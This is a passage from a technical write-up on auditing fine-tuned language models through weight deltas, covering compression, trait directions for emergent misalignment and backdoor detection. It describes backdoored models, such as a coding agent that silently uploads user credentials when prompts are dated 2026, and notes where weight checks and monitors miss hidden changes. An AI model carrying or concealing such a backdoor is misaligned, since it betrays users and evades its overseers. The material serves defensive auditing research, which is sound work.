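Compression experiments show how much of a delta a model needs. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu et al., 2023) introduced DARE, which sets each entry of the delta to zero with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. In supervised fine-tunes, DARE could usually drop 90 percent of the entries with little loss of performance, and 99 percent in a model with 70 billion parameters.

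Dropping entries works because each output of a matrix is a sum of thousands of products of a weight change and an input. Rescaling the remaining entries keeps the expected sum the same, but the random dropping adds error. For an output with 4,096 products of equal size and a drop rate of p = 0.9, the error is typically about 5 percent of the sum if all the products have the same sign. If their signs are random, the products mostly cancel, and the error is typically three times as large as the sum. DARE therefore works best when the weight changes produce products that mostly add up rather than cancel.

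Shiromani tested a formula based on the same idea. The damage is the shift in the model's next-token probabilities caused by dropping entries, divided by the shift that the full delta causes:

$$\text{damage}\approx\frac{p}{(1-p)\,\rho}$$

Here ρ is a form of leverage. It compares the delta's effect on the output with that of a delta whose entries have the same sizes but random signs. The table gives the measured damage for two released models, along with the expected effect of DARE on the delta itself:

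| Entries dropped | Norm of the delta | Cosine with original delta | Damage, OLMo 2 1B RLVR stage (ρ = 474) | Damage, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (ρ = 18.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times | 0.71 | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 3.2 times | 0.32 | 2.0% | 53% |
| 99% | 10 times | 0.10 | 22% | predicted above 100% |

At 90 percent, the OLMo delta more than triples in length and points in a very different direction, but the model's predictions barely change. A large norm therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large effect on behavior, and deltas with a low cosine similarity can still produce similar behavior.

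DARE fails when the drop rate p is too high for the delta. In *DARE the Extreme*, Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on the change in a layer's output that grows with the rescaling factor and with the size of the products of the delta's entries and the layer's inputs. When 99 percent of the entries were dropped, a BERT model's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews fell from 90.25 to 51 percent, about chance. A smaller rescaling factor than DARE's 100 raised it to 85.6 percent. The smaller factor shrinks the expected output a little but greatly reduces the random error.

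Yu and colleagues also found that DARE stopped working after continued pretraining, when changes reached about 0.03 per weight, compared with less than 0.002 for most supervised fine-tunes. Supervised training on enough data can have a similar effect. In *D-QRELO*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on between 100,000 and 14 million mathematics examples. The average change per weight rose from 0.0005 to 0.0021, and existing compression methods performed worse as the deltas grew.

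The usual explanation, that larger entries cause larger errors, can't by itself account for a larger *relative* loss, because doubling every entry also doubles the change that the delta is supposed to make. Shiromani's results suggest that a better explanation is that long runs tend to produce deltas with less coordination for their size. In SFT runs, leverage fell as the weights moved further from the base. According to the formula, a delta with a ρ of 6 should already fail when 90 percent of its entries are dropped.

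An auditor may well encounter DARE, because Deng and colleagues report that model-merging software and published medical and Japanese models use it. Applying DARE with p = 0.9 to a full fine-tune leaves at least 90 percent of the weights identical to the base, as gentle reinforcement learning might. An auditor can distinguish the two because DARE leaves large and small weights unchanged equally often, while in reinforcement learning bf16 rounding mainly removes changes to large weights.

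### Keeping only the signs

*BitDelta*, by Liu, Xiao and colleagues, replaces every entry in a matrix's delta with +α or −α. The scale α starts as the average absolute change in that matrix, and a short calibration then adjusts it so that the compressed model's outputs match the original's. If the delta's entries are Gaussian, the compressed delta has a cosine similarity of √(2/π), or about 0.80, with the true one.

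On Llama 2 7B, the researchers compared it with a low-rank approximation that takes up as much memory:

| Model | GSM8K | MT-Bench (conversation, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 13.6% | not reported |
| Chat version | 22.7% | 6.56 |
| Chat version, signs only | 20.2% | 6.47 |
| Chat version, rank 128 | 11.8% | 5.85 |

The signs of the weight changes preserved most of what fine-tuning had added, but the 128 strongest directions did not. The many weak directions in a full fine-tune therefore contain more than noise.

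Shiromani's comparison keeps the size of every entry in the delta and randomizes the signs, which is the reverse of BitDelta. For the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, the true delta shifts the output about 1,000 times as much as the randomized one. Both have the same norm in every matrix, so any measure of size would give them identical delta profiles.

Later tests of sign-only deltas gave conflicting results. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov, 2025) applied BitDelta to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning, and average accuracy on five tests stayed within 0.7 points of the originals. Li, Song and colleagues tested BitDelta on five other heavily fine-tuned models, where it lost an average of 56 percent of the improvement over the base. Random pruning that kept an eighth of the delta lost 86 percent.

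The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov used multiple-choice questions about common sense and elementary science, which base models already answer well, so a compressed delta could lose a lot without lowering the score. Li, Song and colleagues included tasks that depended on fine-tuning. Their mathematics model solved 88.9 percent of GSM8K, but only 39.2 percent when just the signs of its delta were kept. Its base model solved 5.5 percent. Ordinary deltas from light fine-tuning are highly redundant, but not every modern fine-tune produces a delta like this.

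### Directions for known traits

If direction determines what a delta does, an auditor could compare an unknown delta with one that produces a known behavior. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a research project from 2025, builds such references from pairs of small fine-tunes. The researchers instruct a model to display a trait, such as sycophancy, and collect its answers to simple questions. They then collect answers that display the opposite trait and train one copy of the model on each set, leaving out the instructions. The contrastive weight vector is

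$$w=(\theta_{+}-\theta_{\text{base}})-(\theta_{-}-\theta_{\text{base}})=\theta_{+}-\theta_{-}$$

The subtraction removes changes that both copies share, such as those for the format and length of the answers.

The researchers tested these vectors on emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They computed cosines between "evil" vectors and the deltas from fine-tuning on either emergent-misalignment datasets or control datasets. Apart from "a few weird cases", the cosine predicted which deltas came from the harmful datasets, without requiring any example of the model misbehaving.

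The test was easier than an audit would be. Some of the "evil" vectors came from emergent-misalignment datasets, so part of the match could reflect similar data rather than a general trait. The researchers also used LoRA because it worked better for monitoring than full fine-tuning. If an outside developer's adapter starts from a different random A matrix, its cosine similarity with the reference could be much lower even if it produces the same behavior. The researchers call the measure crude and possibly unreliable, and note that it may detect only kinds of misalignment that people already recognize.

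Studies also disagree about whether emergent misalignment has a common direction. Balwani reports relatively high cosines between the weight updates of misaligned models trained on different harmful datasets. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, find no general misalignment direction that transfers between such models, although directions specific to one dataset do predict bad behavior. They also find that emergent misalignment depends strongly on the format of the training data. Shared formatting could therefore raise the cosines between harmful fine-tunes. A fair control would be a model fine-tuned on harmless data in the same format.

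*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) includes a matched control of this kind. Its method is related, but it tracks activations along seven alignment-related directions, so it requires running the model, unlike a weight comparison. Harmless fine-tuning also caused large shifts, but the pattern across the seven directions still separated it from harmful fine-tuning. On 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, the monitor missed 1.8 percent of dangerous cases and raised false alarms in 2.0 percent of safe ones.

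### Checking a stated origin

The cosine is most useful for detecting a shared training stage. Suppose a model card names Llama-3.1-8B as the base, but the developer started from the instruct version, whose delta has an ε of 0.045. If further training added a perpendicular change with an ε of 0.015, the finished model's delta would have a cosine of 0.95 with Meta's instruct delta. Independent instruction tuning would be very unlikely to produce a cosine that high, given that two runs of the same recipe had a cosine of 0.08.

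A high cosine can also come from an error in the comparison. If the auditor subtracts the wrong base from both models, both deltas contain the same large difference between the right and wrong bases, which can bring their cosine close to 1. Two QLoRA models can also look related because both contain the compression error of the same 4-bit base. Recomputing the deltas with the correct base, compressed if necessary, removes these false matches.

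When a developer publishes the training data and settings, an auditor can repeat the run and compute the cosine similarity between the two deltas. The auditor should judge that cosine against those from runs on other data, rather than by how close it is to 1. In Altaf's experiments, a cosine of 0.08 would have been good evidence for the Wikipedia recipe, since runs on other data reached at most 0.006. A cosine near zero would be weak evidence against a stated recipe if the developer trained the model with LoRA, or if someone applied DARE before publishing it.

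A match also doesn't rule out additional, undisclosed training. If a backdoor added a perpendicular change a tenth as large as the rest of the delta, the delta's cosine similarity with a clean repeat would fall only from 0.0800 to 0.0796.

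## Building a reference range and judging one checkpoint

An ε of 0.03 in one matrix may be ordinary for fine-tunes of one base model and unusual for fine-tunes of another. To judge a checkpoint, an auditor therefore needs reference fine-tunes of the same base model, measured in exactly the same way as the checkpoint.

### Confirming the base version

Every later step depends on subtracting the right checkpoint, so the auditor can begin with a test of shared ancestry. Thakur and Khoury calibrate their score against independently trained checkpoints, and in a case study it correctly classified three public LLaMA-2 checkpoints as related and seven as unrelated. The independence tests of Zhu and colleagues compare two models' similarity with that of simulated copies that independent training would have been equally likely to produce. The resulting p-value is the probability of seeing such high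 similarity between models with separate origins.

These tests don't identify the exact starting checkpoint. Llama-3.1-8B, its instruct version and any intermediate checkpoints all share an origin, so a model trained from any of them would pass. The relative norm often shows which one was used. If someone adds a perpendicular change with an ε of 0.015 to the instruct version, the relative norm is 0.015 when subtracting the instruct version and 0.047 when subtracting the pretrained base.

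Distance is less useful when the further training was long. With an ε of 0.8, as after heavy continued pretraining, the two results would be 0.800 and 0.801. A projection still works. Let D be the instruct version minus the base, and Δ the suspect minus the base, both treated as long vectors:

$$c=\frac{\langle \Delta,D\rangle}{\|D\|^2}$$

If the further training was unrelated to D, c is near 0 for a model that started from the base and near 1 for one that started from the instruct version. In a model with 7 billion weights, chance would typically shift c by only 0.0002 if the entries are independent, even at an ε of 0.8. Long training can also lower c by erasing the starting weights. A value near 0.5 could mean that someone averaged two models.

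A similar error is to use a base that is too early, so that the difference includes an earlier training stage as well as the update. The trusted base in Bulut's experiments was a fine-tune of Google's Gemma 3 270M on 4,200 coding examples. The updates under review used 900 to 5,400 examples, so subtracting Google's release would have combined each update with an earlier stage of similar size. A much larger earlier stage can hide the later change, as SFT hides reinforcement learning in a base-to-chat comparison.

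### Choosing reference fine-tunes

Fair reference models are trained with the same method as the suspect checkpoint, and the checkpoint's profile usually narrows down what that method was. Changes of exactly zero across whole module types and a sharp drop in the singular values point to LoRA. A tiny ε with mostly unchanged weights points to reinforcement learning or very light fine-tuning, and cosines far below 0.99 point to continued pretraining. A mismatch between the profile and the method named in the model card is already a finding.

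The best references are ones the auditor trains, because the auditor then knows their data and settings. They should start from the same revision of the base model as the suspect and train the same modules, with a similar optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and number format. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of hidden tool calls, likewise specifies a benign fine-tune with the same base, LoRA configuration and number of epochs. Bulut did not test references trained with a different recipe from the suspects'.

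The training data may matter less than the settings. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, describes a method that ranks tokens by how strongly a delta acts on them, and it worked with references trained on an unrelated task. This may not carry over to delta profiles, because Altaf found that the kind of text noticeably changed the stable rank in SmolLM2.

Khilar's method needs at least five clean models plus a separate reference, while Bulut used 22 references for one part of the analysis and 30 for another. Training this many models is quick when they are small. Bulut trained and checked 1,520 fine-tunes of the 270M model in 38.5 hours on one workstation, or about 91 seconds each, so 22 references would take about 33 minutes. On the same text, a model with 8 billion parameters would need about 30 times as much computation and much more memory.

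The references should differ in random seed and data sample, or the range will be too narrow. If the suspect checkpoint's training recipe is unknown, the auditor can also vary the learning rate and the length of the run. The wider range makes false alarms less likely but small anomalies harder to see.

Public derivatives are another source. *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas* (2025) comes with a table that lists each upload's declared base model and their relationship. An auditor can use it to find candidates, but it has no columns for learning rates, training steps or weight changes, and its entries end in March 2025. Public uploads may also include duplicates, backdoored models, or several releases from one developer. Fine-tunes that one developer made with the same script provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

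Existing research collections don't provide a reference range. *Delta Activations* (2025) built a pool by fine-tuning base models on data from different domains, but it describes each model by its activations on fixed prompts, not by its weights. Wang's comparison has only one official instruct model for each base, so it shows how developers differ, not how fine-tunes of one base vary.

The largest effort was TrojAI, a US intelligence research program on backdoors that released sets of models for testing detectors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis performs best on smaller models when reference sets are available. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports that the ninth round had only 210 training models for nine combinations of task and architecture,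 or about 23 per combination, including both clean and poisoned models. This was too few for several of the paper's classifiers. The models were small encoders such as RoBERTa, so they can't serve as references for a Llama or Qwen fine-tune.

### Scoring a cell

To remove the overall level, the auditor divides each cell's ε by the median over all the changed cells of that model and takes the logarithm:

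$$x_c=\ln\frac{\varepsilon_c}{\operatorname{median}(\varepsilon)}$$

On this scale, a cell at twice the median is as far from zero as one at half the median. For each cell, the auditor then finds the median of x_c among the references, written m_c, and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the references from m_c. The robust z-score is

$$z_c=\frac{x_c-m_c}{1.4826\,\text{MAD}_c}$$

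The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the values are Gaussian.

The median and MAD protect against a bad reference. Suppose five references have x values of 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.90, and the suspect has 0.40. The median is 0.06 and the MAD is 0.02, so the robust z-score is 11.5. With the mean and standard deviation, the extreme reference would lower the score to 0.5 and hide the anomaly. Using the lowest and highest reference values as limits has a similar weakness. Khilar points out that adding a clean model can only widen such a range.

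Khilar's results also show why the overall level of the weight changes has to be removed. The original version of the detector falsely flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the references' learning rate. After Khilar rescaled the deltas to the references' median size, it flagged none. Khilar rescaled each group of matrices separately, which suits a method based on directions. In a profile of sizes, separate rescaling would erase the differences being measured, so the auditor should use one factor for the whole model. The overall level is still worth reporting, because it can be inconsistent with the stated recipe.

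The spread also has to come from the same base model. Khilar divided the size of each group's change by that group's median among clean fine-tunes. The ratios ranged from 0.960 to 1.047 in SmolLM2-360M, from 0.852 to 1.199 in GPT-2 medium, and from 0.595 to 1.274 in Qwen2.5-0.5B. A ratio of 0.8 would be far below the range for SmolLM2 but well within the range for Qwen.

A small reference set gives an unreliable estimate of the spread. With Gaussian data and a known spread, 0.27 percent of clean cells have a z-score beyond ±3. If the auditor estimates the mean and standard deviation from the references, the share rises to about 0.8 percent with 22 references and about 5 percent with five. The MAD is even less precise than the standard deviation. Setting a minimum spread prevents enormous scores when a few references happen to agree. For token scores, Bulut used a fixed minimum of 0.5, while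 Khilar used the 20th percentile of all spreads.

The auditor can also compare each cell with its neighbors by subtracting the median x of the same module type in the two layers on either side. This finds a change isolated to one layer even without references, but it misses a change that varies smoothly with depth. A layer whose base weights are unusually small will also stand out in every fine-tune, so the auditor needs to do the same calculation for the references.

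Cells with no change need to be handled separately because zero has no logarithm. If a developer froze 16 of 32 layers, half the cells are zero, and including them would distort the model's median. Comparing a frozen cell with references in which it was trained also produces a false outlier, so Khilar drops such cells. Some cells may be frozen only because of the training software. MLX-LM, the library Bulut used, always freezes the embeddings and final normalization gains during full fine-tuning.

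### How many flags a clean model produces

A profile of a 32-layer model with seven module types has 224 cells. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per cell, a clean model has 2.24 flags on average. If the cells were independent, 89 percent of clean models would have at least one flag. Neighboring cells tend to vary together, so the flags cluster in some models, but the average stays the same.

Large outliers are common in other weight comparisons too. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, flagged any row of weights whose change was more than three standard deviations above average. The largest score was 14.64 in a poisoned LoRA fine-tune and 14.08 in a clean one. Even if the values were Gaussian, about 11 rows in an 8,192-row matrix would pass that threshold by chance. When Bulut compared each clean reference with the others, the highest token scores ranged from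 5.8 to 14.2, while a row that revealed a real backdoor scored only 9.9.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of cells. For a 5 percent chance of any false alarm, each cell gets 0.05/224 = 0.00022, which corresponds to a z-score of about ±3.7 for Gaussian data. Real cells may have more extreme values than a Gaussian predicts, so ranks are safer. If b of n references are at least as extreme as the suspect,

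$$p=\frac{b+1}{n+1}$$

With 22 references, p can't fall below 1/23, or 0.043, however extreme the suspect is. Reaching 0.00022 would take 4,479 references. On average, a clean suspect would have the highest value of all 23 models in about ten of its 224 cells, so ranking highest in one cell isn't evidence against a suspect.

A better approach is to rank each model by its largest absolute z-score. To keep the comparison fair, the auditor pools the suspect with the 22 references and scores each of the 23 models against the other 22. This is a single test, so it needs no correction for the number of cells, and it accounts for correlation between cells. Khilar handles the maximum over many groups of matrices in a similar way. The test needs at least 19 references to reach a p-value of 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. With five references, the lowest possible p-value is 0.17.

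The p-value is valid only if a clean suspect would come from the same population as the references. A clean model trained with a different recipe can be the most extreme of the 23. A single maximum can also miss moderate deviations spread across a whole layer. An auditor who wants to catch those should choose a second measure, such as the largest layer average of |z|, before looking at the suspect, and require p to be at most 0.025 for each measure.

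### What existing tools report

Several free tools compute parts of a profile. modeldelta reports the norm, cosine, sparsity and singular values of each delta. *Understand Training Changes* reports similar measures, groups them by module type and checks for frozen layers. weightscope reports the share of weights that changed and the largest change in each tensor. None of their descriptions mentions reference fine-tunes of the same base or a correction for testing many cells.

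Their automatic labels can therefore mislead. modeldelta labels a fine-tune "surgical" below an ε of 1.5 percent, "standard" up to 5 percent, "heavy" up to 12 percent and "extreme" above that. Given Wang's measurements, it would label the official instruct version of Mistral-7B "extreme" for version 0.1 and "surgical" for version 0.3. It would also label Llama-3.2-1B "extreme".

weightscope's *Model diff* for Qwen2.5-0.5B and its official instruct version suggests a "full retrain or independently trained model", with medium confidence, because 97.93 percent of the weights changed. Wang found a cosine of 0.998 for the same pair, which rules out independent training. With the ε of 0.045 that Wang measured, the rounding formula from the section on reinforcement learning predicts that about 96 percent of the weights should change, so the share is ordinary.

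Wang also suggests a cosine of at least 0.999 and an ε of at most 0.05 as default limits for deciding when two models can share a layer in memory. But the ε limit would be a poor test of legitimacy, because both official Llama 3.2 instruct models in the comparison exceed it.

### From patterns to explanations

Most unusual profiles have several innocent explanations, and a specific check can often distinguish them.

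| Observed pattern | Ordinary explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact zeros in some modules | LoRA on selected modules, frozen layers, software defaults, rounding | See whether the zeros follow module type, depth or weight size |
| Low rank everywhere | Merged LoRA, compressed delta | Look for the same cutoff in each matrix and compare with LoRA references |
| One isolated layer | Training of one layer, higher learning rate there, targeted edit, part of another model | Compare with references, then check the spectrum and neuron order |
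| Large change in embeddings | New or reordered tokens, new language, different handling of a shared output head | Match rows by token and recompute ε |
| Near-zero cosine throughout | Wrong base or revision, reordered weights, separate pretraining | Try other revisions, then an ancestry test that ignores neuron order |
| All cells larger by one factor | Higher learning rate, more steps, an extra training stage | Compare the level with the recipe and try later starting checkpoints |

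The order of the checks matters. If someone reordered a layer's neurons, for example, the auditor should restore the original order before interpreting the layer's ε or spectrum.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a model card describes a full fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B on customer-service dialogues, with 1,000 AdamW steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and float32 master weights. The auditor trains 22 references with these settings on other dialogues. Every number from here on is invented.

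The average cosine with the named base is 0.9998, and the projection test gives c = 0.00 for the instruct version, so the stated starting point looks right. All 224 cells changed, and the singular values have no common cutoff, as expected for full fine-tuning. The median ε is 0.021, compared with 0.015 in the references. This 1.4-fold difference would fit either a learning rate 1.4 times as high or, if the steps partly cancel, about twice as many steps.

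The table shows six of the cells. The spread is 1.4826 times the MAD.

| Cell | ε | Ratio to the suspect's median | Typical ratio in references | Spread of x | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, down | 0.0225 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Layer 19, down | 0.0420 | 2.00 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 12.7 |
| Layer 20, down | 0.0223 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 0.05 | 0.0 |
| Layer 19, up | 0.0261 | 1.24 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 3.4 |
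| Layer 19, query | 0.0195 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.06 | −0.4 |
| Layer 31, value | 0.0310 | 1.48 | 1.40 | 0.08 | 0.7 |

The value projection in layer 31 has the second-largest ε in the table, but the references show the same pattern there. The up projection in layer 19 has a z-score of 3.4, which is weak evidence because the references have up to five cells beyond ±3. The down projection in layer 19 scores 12.7, well above the largest scores in the references, which range from 3.4 to 6.8. The suspect therefore ranks first of 23, giving a p-value of 0.043. With 22 references, a score of 7 would have given the same p-value, so the auditor needs other evidence to judge how unusual the cell is.

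The delta of that matrix has a stable rank of 1.4, compared with 300 to 420 in the references, so a single direction contains 71 percent of its energy. The size of the delta is consistent with this. An ordinary change for this cell would have an ε of about 0.022, and reaching 0.042 takes a perpendicular addition of 0.036, which would contain 72 percent of the energy.

One weight in the matrix also moved by 0.031. Miahi and Belilovsky's limit for the stated recipe is about 0.014. Doubling the number of steps would raise the limit to only 0.028, so the longer run that might explain the overall level can't explain this weight's change. This check doesn't depend on how well the auditor chose the references.

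A reasonable verdict would be: "The weights are consistent with a full fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B, probably with more steps or a higher learning rate than stated. The down projection in layer 19 contains an additional, nearly rank-one change that the stated recipe doesn't explain. The weight comparison doesn't show what this change does."

A rank-one change to one down projection may have an innocent explanation. Some methods for correcting a single fact make this kind of change, and the developer may have used one after training without mentioning it. The auditor can ask for the checkpoint from before the edit. If the developer doesn't provide it, the auditor can remove the strongest direction from that matrix's delta and compare the answers of the original and modified models on a wide range of prompts. Any differences would give a clue to the edit's purpose. Even if the answers were the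 same, the edit could still affect prompts the auditor didn't try.

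## How well weight differences expose backdoored fine-tunes

Ordinary testing can miss a backdoor if nobody knows its trigger, but the weights that produce it are still in the file. So researchers have searched for backdoors in the size of the weight delta, in its strongest directions, and in the words those directions make more likely. Some of these searches worked very well on particular backdoors, but simple tests that run the model often did at least as well.

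### Comparing the size of the change

*SilentCall* tests whether a poisoned model moves further from its base than a clean one. It fine-tunes Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with LoRA to carry out software tasks by issuing shell commands. The poisoned versions behave normally unless the date in their instructions falls in 2026, in which case they add a command that uploads the user's credentials. They did this on at least 99.6 percent of requests dated 2026 and never mentioned it in their replies. The control for each size is a benign model trained on the same conversations without the poisoned half.

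They measured drift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic, using 100,000 sampled weights from each matrix and keeping the largest value in the model:

| Model | Benign | Poisoned | Ratio | Poisoned, after as many steps as benign | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 0.0058 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 0.0352 | 1.25 |

The poisoned runs used twice as much data as the benign ones and took 398 steps instead of 200. The last two columns are meant to correct for this difference by using a poisoned checkpoint from step 199. A gap remained, so the paper attributes the extra drift to the poisoned data.

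The comparison still isn't equal. Both runs used a cosine schedule, which normally lowers the learning rate to near zero by the end. At step 199 the poisoned run was only halfway through its schedule, while the benign run had finished. By the formula for partly cancelling steps, this difference alone would move the poisoned model's trained weights about 1.36 times as far as the benign model's. The estimate is rough because the KS statistic isn't proportional to movement, but the schedule could explain the whole gap for the 8B model.

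The control also can't separate the effect of malicious training from that of extra training, so the ratios may show only that the poisoned models had more to learn. A better control would add the same number of conversations that teach a harmless behavior that depends on the date.

The KS values are surprisingly high. If the base weights were Gaussian, a value of 0.028 would require an ε of about 0.5, far more than 200 steps of LoRA should produce. In both models, the largest value came from the gate projection of the same early layer. That matrix may contain many weights near zero, which even a small update would spread out. If so, the result depends on a peculiarity of Qwen3 and may not hold for other base models.

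An auditor who repeats the measurement should sample the same positions in both checkpoints. Two independent samples of 100,000 weights from the same distribution typically give a KS statistic of about 0.004, which is higher than the benign 4B model's 0.0030.

Each ratio is based on a single benign run, so the ranking test from the previous section can't give a p-value below 0.5. *SilentCall* suggests treating a ratio above 1.3 as suspicious, but that threshold would miss the poisoned 8B checkpoint at step 199.

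Outside auditors can rarely build this control, because they would need the suspect model's training settings and its training conversations with the poisoned ones removed. A publisher who planted a backdoor has no reason to release that data or describe the training recipe honestly. The paper includes no test of how much the two recipes can differ before the comparison stops working.

The same researchers got clearer results from running the models. At a very high temperature, which makes a model's output more random, the poisoned models issued the malicious command on 2 to 4 percent of prompts without the trigger. The benign models never did in 12,000 trials at high temperatures. A separate monitor that checked each command before it ran caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73 percent of legitimate ones. Both tests had only one malicious command to find, and in the first test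 the researchers knew what it looked like.

### Watching the strongest directions

Zhong and Raghunathan use the direction of the delta instead of its size. Their method, WeightWatch, works in four steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the base model's attention output projection and MLP down projection from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of each delta and keep its 20 strongest output vectors, which gives 40 directions per layer.
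3. Run ordinary conversations through the fine-tuned model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the residual-stream vector of any token.
4. Monitor new conversations, and flag any in which a token's cosine falls outside the recorded range.

If fine-tuning taught the model to react to a rare phrase, one of the strong directions in the weight difference should correspond to that reaction, and ordinary conversations should rarely produce extreme values along it.

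The false-positive rate has a simple upper limit. Among n ordinary conversations, the newest is as likely as any other to have the highest value along a given direction, so the chance is 1/n, and the same goes for the lowest value. For t directions,

$$P(\text{false flag})\ \lesssim\ \frac{2t}{n}$$

In a 32-layer model, WeightWatch skips the last three layers and monitors 1,160 directions. With 45,000 earlier conversations, the limit is about 5 percent, which doubles to 10 percent because the method keeps separate ranges for user and assistant tokens. The measured rates were below 1 percent, probably because the same unusual conversations set the extremes in many directions.

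The main tests used versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present:

| Training | Trigger | Triggered completions flagged | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | Several words together | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | Any one of several words | 66.67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | A stated year | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | A topic | 100% | 0.20% |
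| Full fine-tuning | One word | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 100% | 0.59% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 93.33% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned RLHF | One phrase | 99.81% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarize these results as 93 to 100 percent detection, but that range leaves out the LoRA model, for which detection was 66.67 percent. They suggest that its triggers, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", also appeared in the ordinary conversations and widened the normal range. But when they trained another model with rarer trigger words, detection of completions rose only to 69.70 percent.

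The directions contain information that size alone doesn't. For the five models with poisoned RLHF, WeightWatch flagged at least 98.7 percent of triggered prompts. A simpler monitor, which measured only how far the fine-tuned model's activations were from the base model's, flagged between 11.5 and 97.4 percent. Ordinary safety training also changes activations, and a single distance can't separate that change from the backdoor's. Subtracting the base weights matters too. When the monitor used singular vectors from the fine-tuned matrices instead of the weight differences, it caught every triggered completion in two models but only 7 percent in another.

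WeightWatch may respond to a model's recognition of the trigger rather than to the harmful behavior. In the full fine-tunes with a one-word trigger, it flagged every triggered prompt at step 100, before the backdoors formed at around step 250. Half of the 1,252 training examples contained the trigger, so the trigger may also have left an unusually strong trace. A backdoor that makes up a small part of a long fine-tune could be harder to detect.

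### A monitor is not a verdict on a file

WeightWatch tests whether a conversation is unusual, not whether a checkpoint has a backdoor, so it will flag some conversations even in a clean model. At a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, a service with 100,000 conversations a day would have about 500 false flags a day. A backdoor adds flags only when someone uses the trigger, so an auditor who tests a downloaded model without knowing the trigger may see nothing unusual. The method is better suited to a service that can block a suspicious conversation as it happens.

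Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for changes from fine-tuning without knowing in advance what they were. They ran a million conversations through the instruct versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had another language model summarize the conversations with the most extreme values along each direction. Emoji came up in 26 summaries for Qwen but one or two for each of the others. Qwen did use emoji more often, in 50 percent of replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama.

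The search missed other topics. Between 1.7 and 3.7 percent of the examples sampled from OLMo's fine-tuning data concerned politics, but none of the summaries for OLMo mentioned politics. The lack of a topic in the summaries is therefore weak evidence that the training data didn't include it. This kind of search can also find a trigger only if the trigger appears in the million conversations.

### Translating a delta into words

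An auditor can look for a backdoor's effect without any triggered conversation by translating the delta into words. The operation that the output head uses to score tokens can also score any direction u:

$$s=E\,(g\odot u)$$

E is the output head, g is the final normalization gain, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication of the two vectors. A token with an unusually high score has a row that points in nearly the same direction as u.

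Bulut used this projection to turn each weight delta into a one-page summary with two tables. The first lists tokens that align with the strongest directions in any layer. The second covers the last layer's MLP, whose output passes through only a normalization step before the output head. A script takes 115 tokens from the answers to six sample tasks, feeds each token's embedding to this MLP in the base and the fine-tuned model, and subtracts one output from the other. It then lists the five tokens that the difference raises most and reports how many clean references raise the same ones.

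In the main test, the backdoor made Gemma 3 270M write code that sent web requests to a host ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test" if the prompt contained a secret project name. On one backdoored model's page, "invalid" and four variants of it scored highest at the token "test", which happened in none of the 22 references. That row's score was ordinary for a clean model, so only the word "invalid" revealed the backdoor.

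A language model, GPT-6 Astra, read each page along with the sample tasks and a description of what the update was meant to do. Bulut compared this with a test of the models' outputs that takes little compute and doesn't use the trigger. The test ran the base and fine-tuned models once each on the six tasks and their answers, then listed the tokens to which the fine-tuned model gave at least twice the probability that the base model did. GPT-6 Astra also read this list.

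| Models reviewed | Flagged from weights | Flagged from outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored full fine-tunes | 40 of 47 | 46 of 47 |
| Clean full fine-tunes | 7 of 320 | 1 of 160 |
| Backdoored LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 41 of 48 |
| Clean LoRA adapters | 0 of 48 | 1 of 48 |

The output test works because, even without the trigger, the fine-tuned model gives "invalid" a higher probability than the base model does, although it still writes the correct host. For full fine-tunes, the two methods' detection rates did not differ significantly (p = 0.07).

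The weight review failed completely on LoRA, mainly because these adapters changed only attention matrices. The last MLP was identical to the base model's, so the second table was empty. The first table still listed a form of "invalid" for seven of the 48 backdoored adapters, but the reviewer flagged none of them. WeightWatch's results show that this is a limitation of the page, not of LoRA in general.

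For full fine-tunes, there is good evidence that the reviewer found the backdoor itself. It described the change correctly in all 40 cases. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 models when Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, but flagged 41 when Bulut removed the same number of other rows. It also flagged only one of the 47 when the description of the update allowed the new host.

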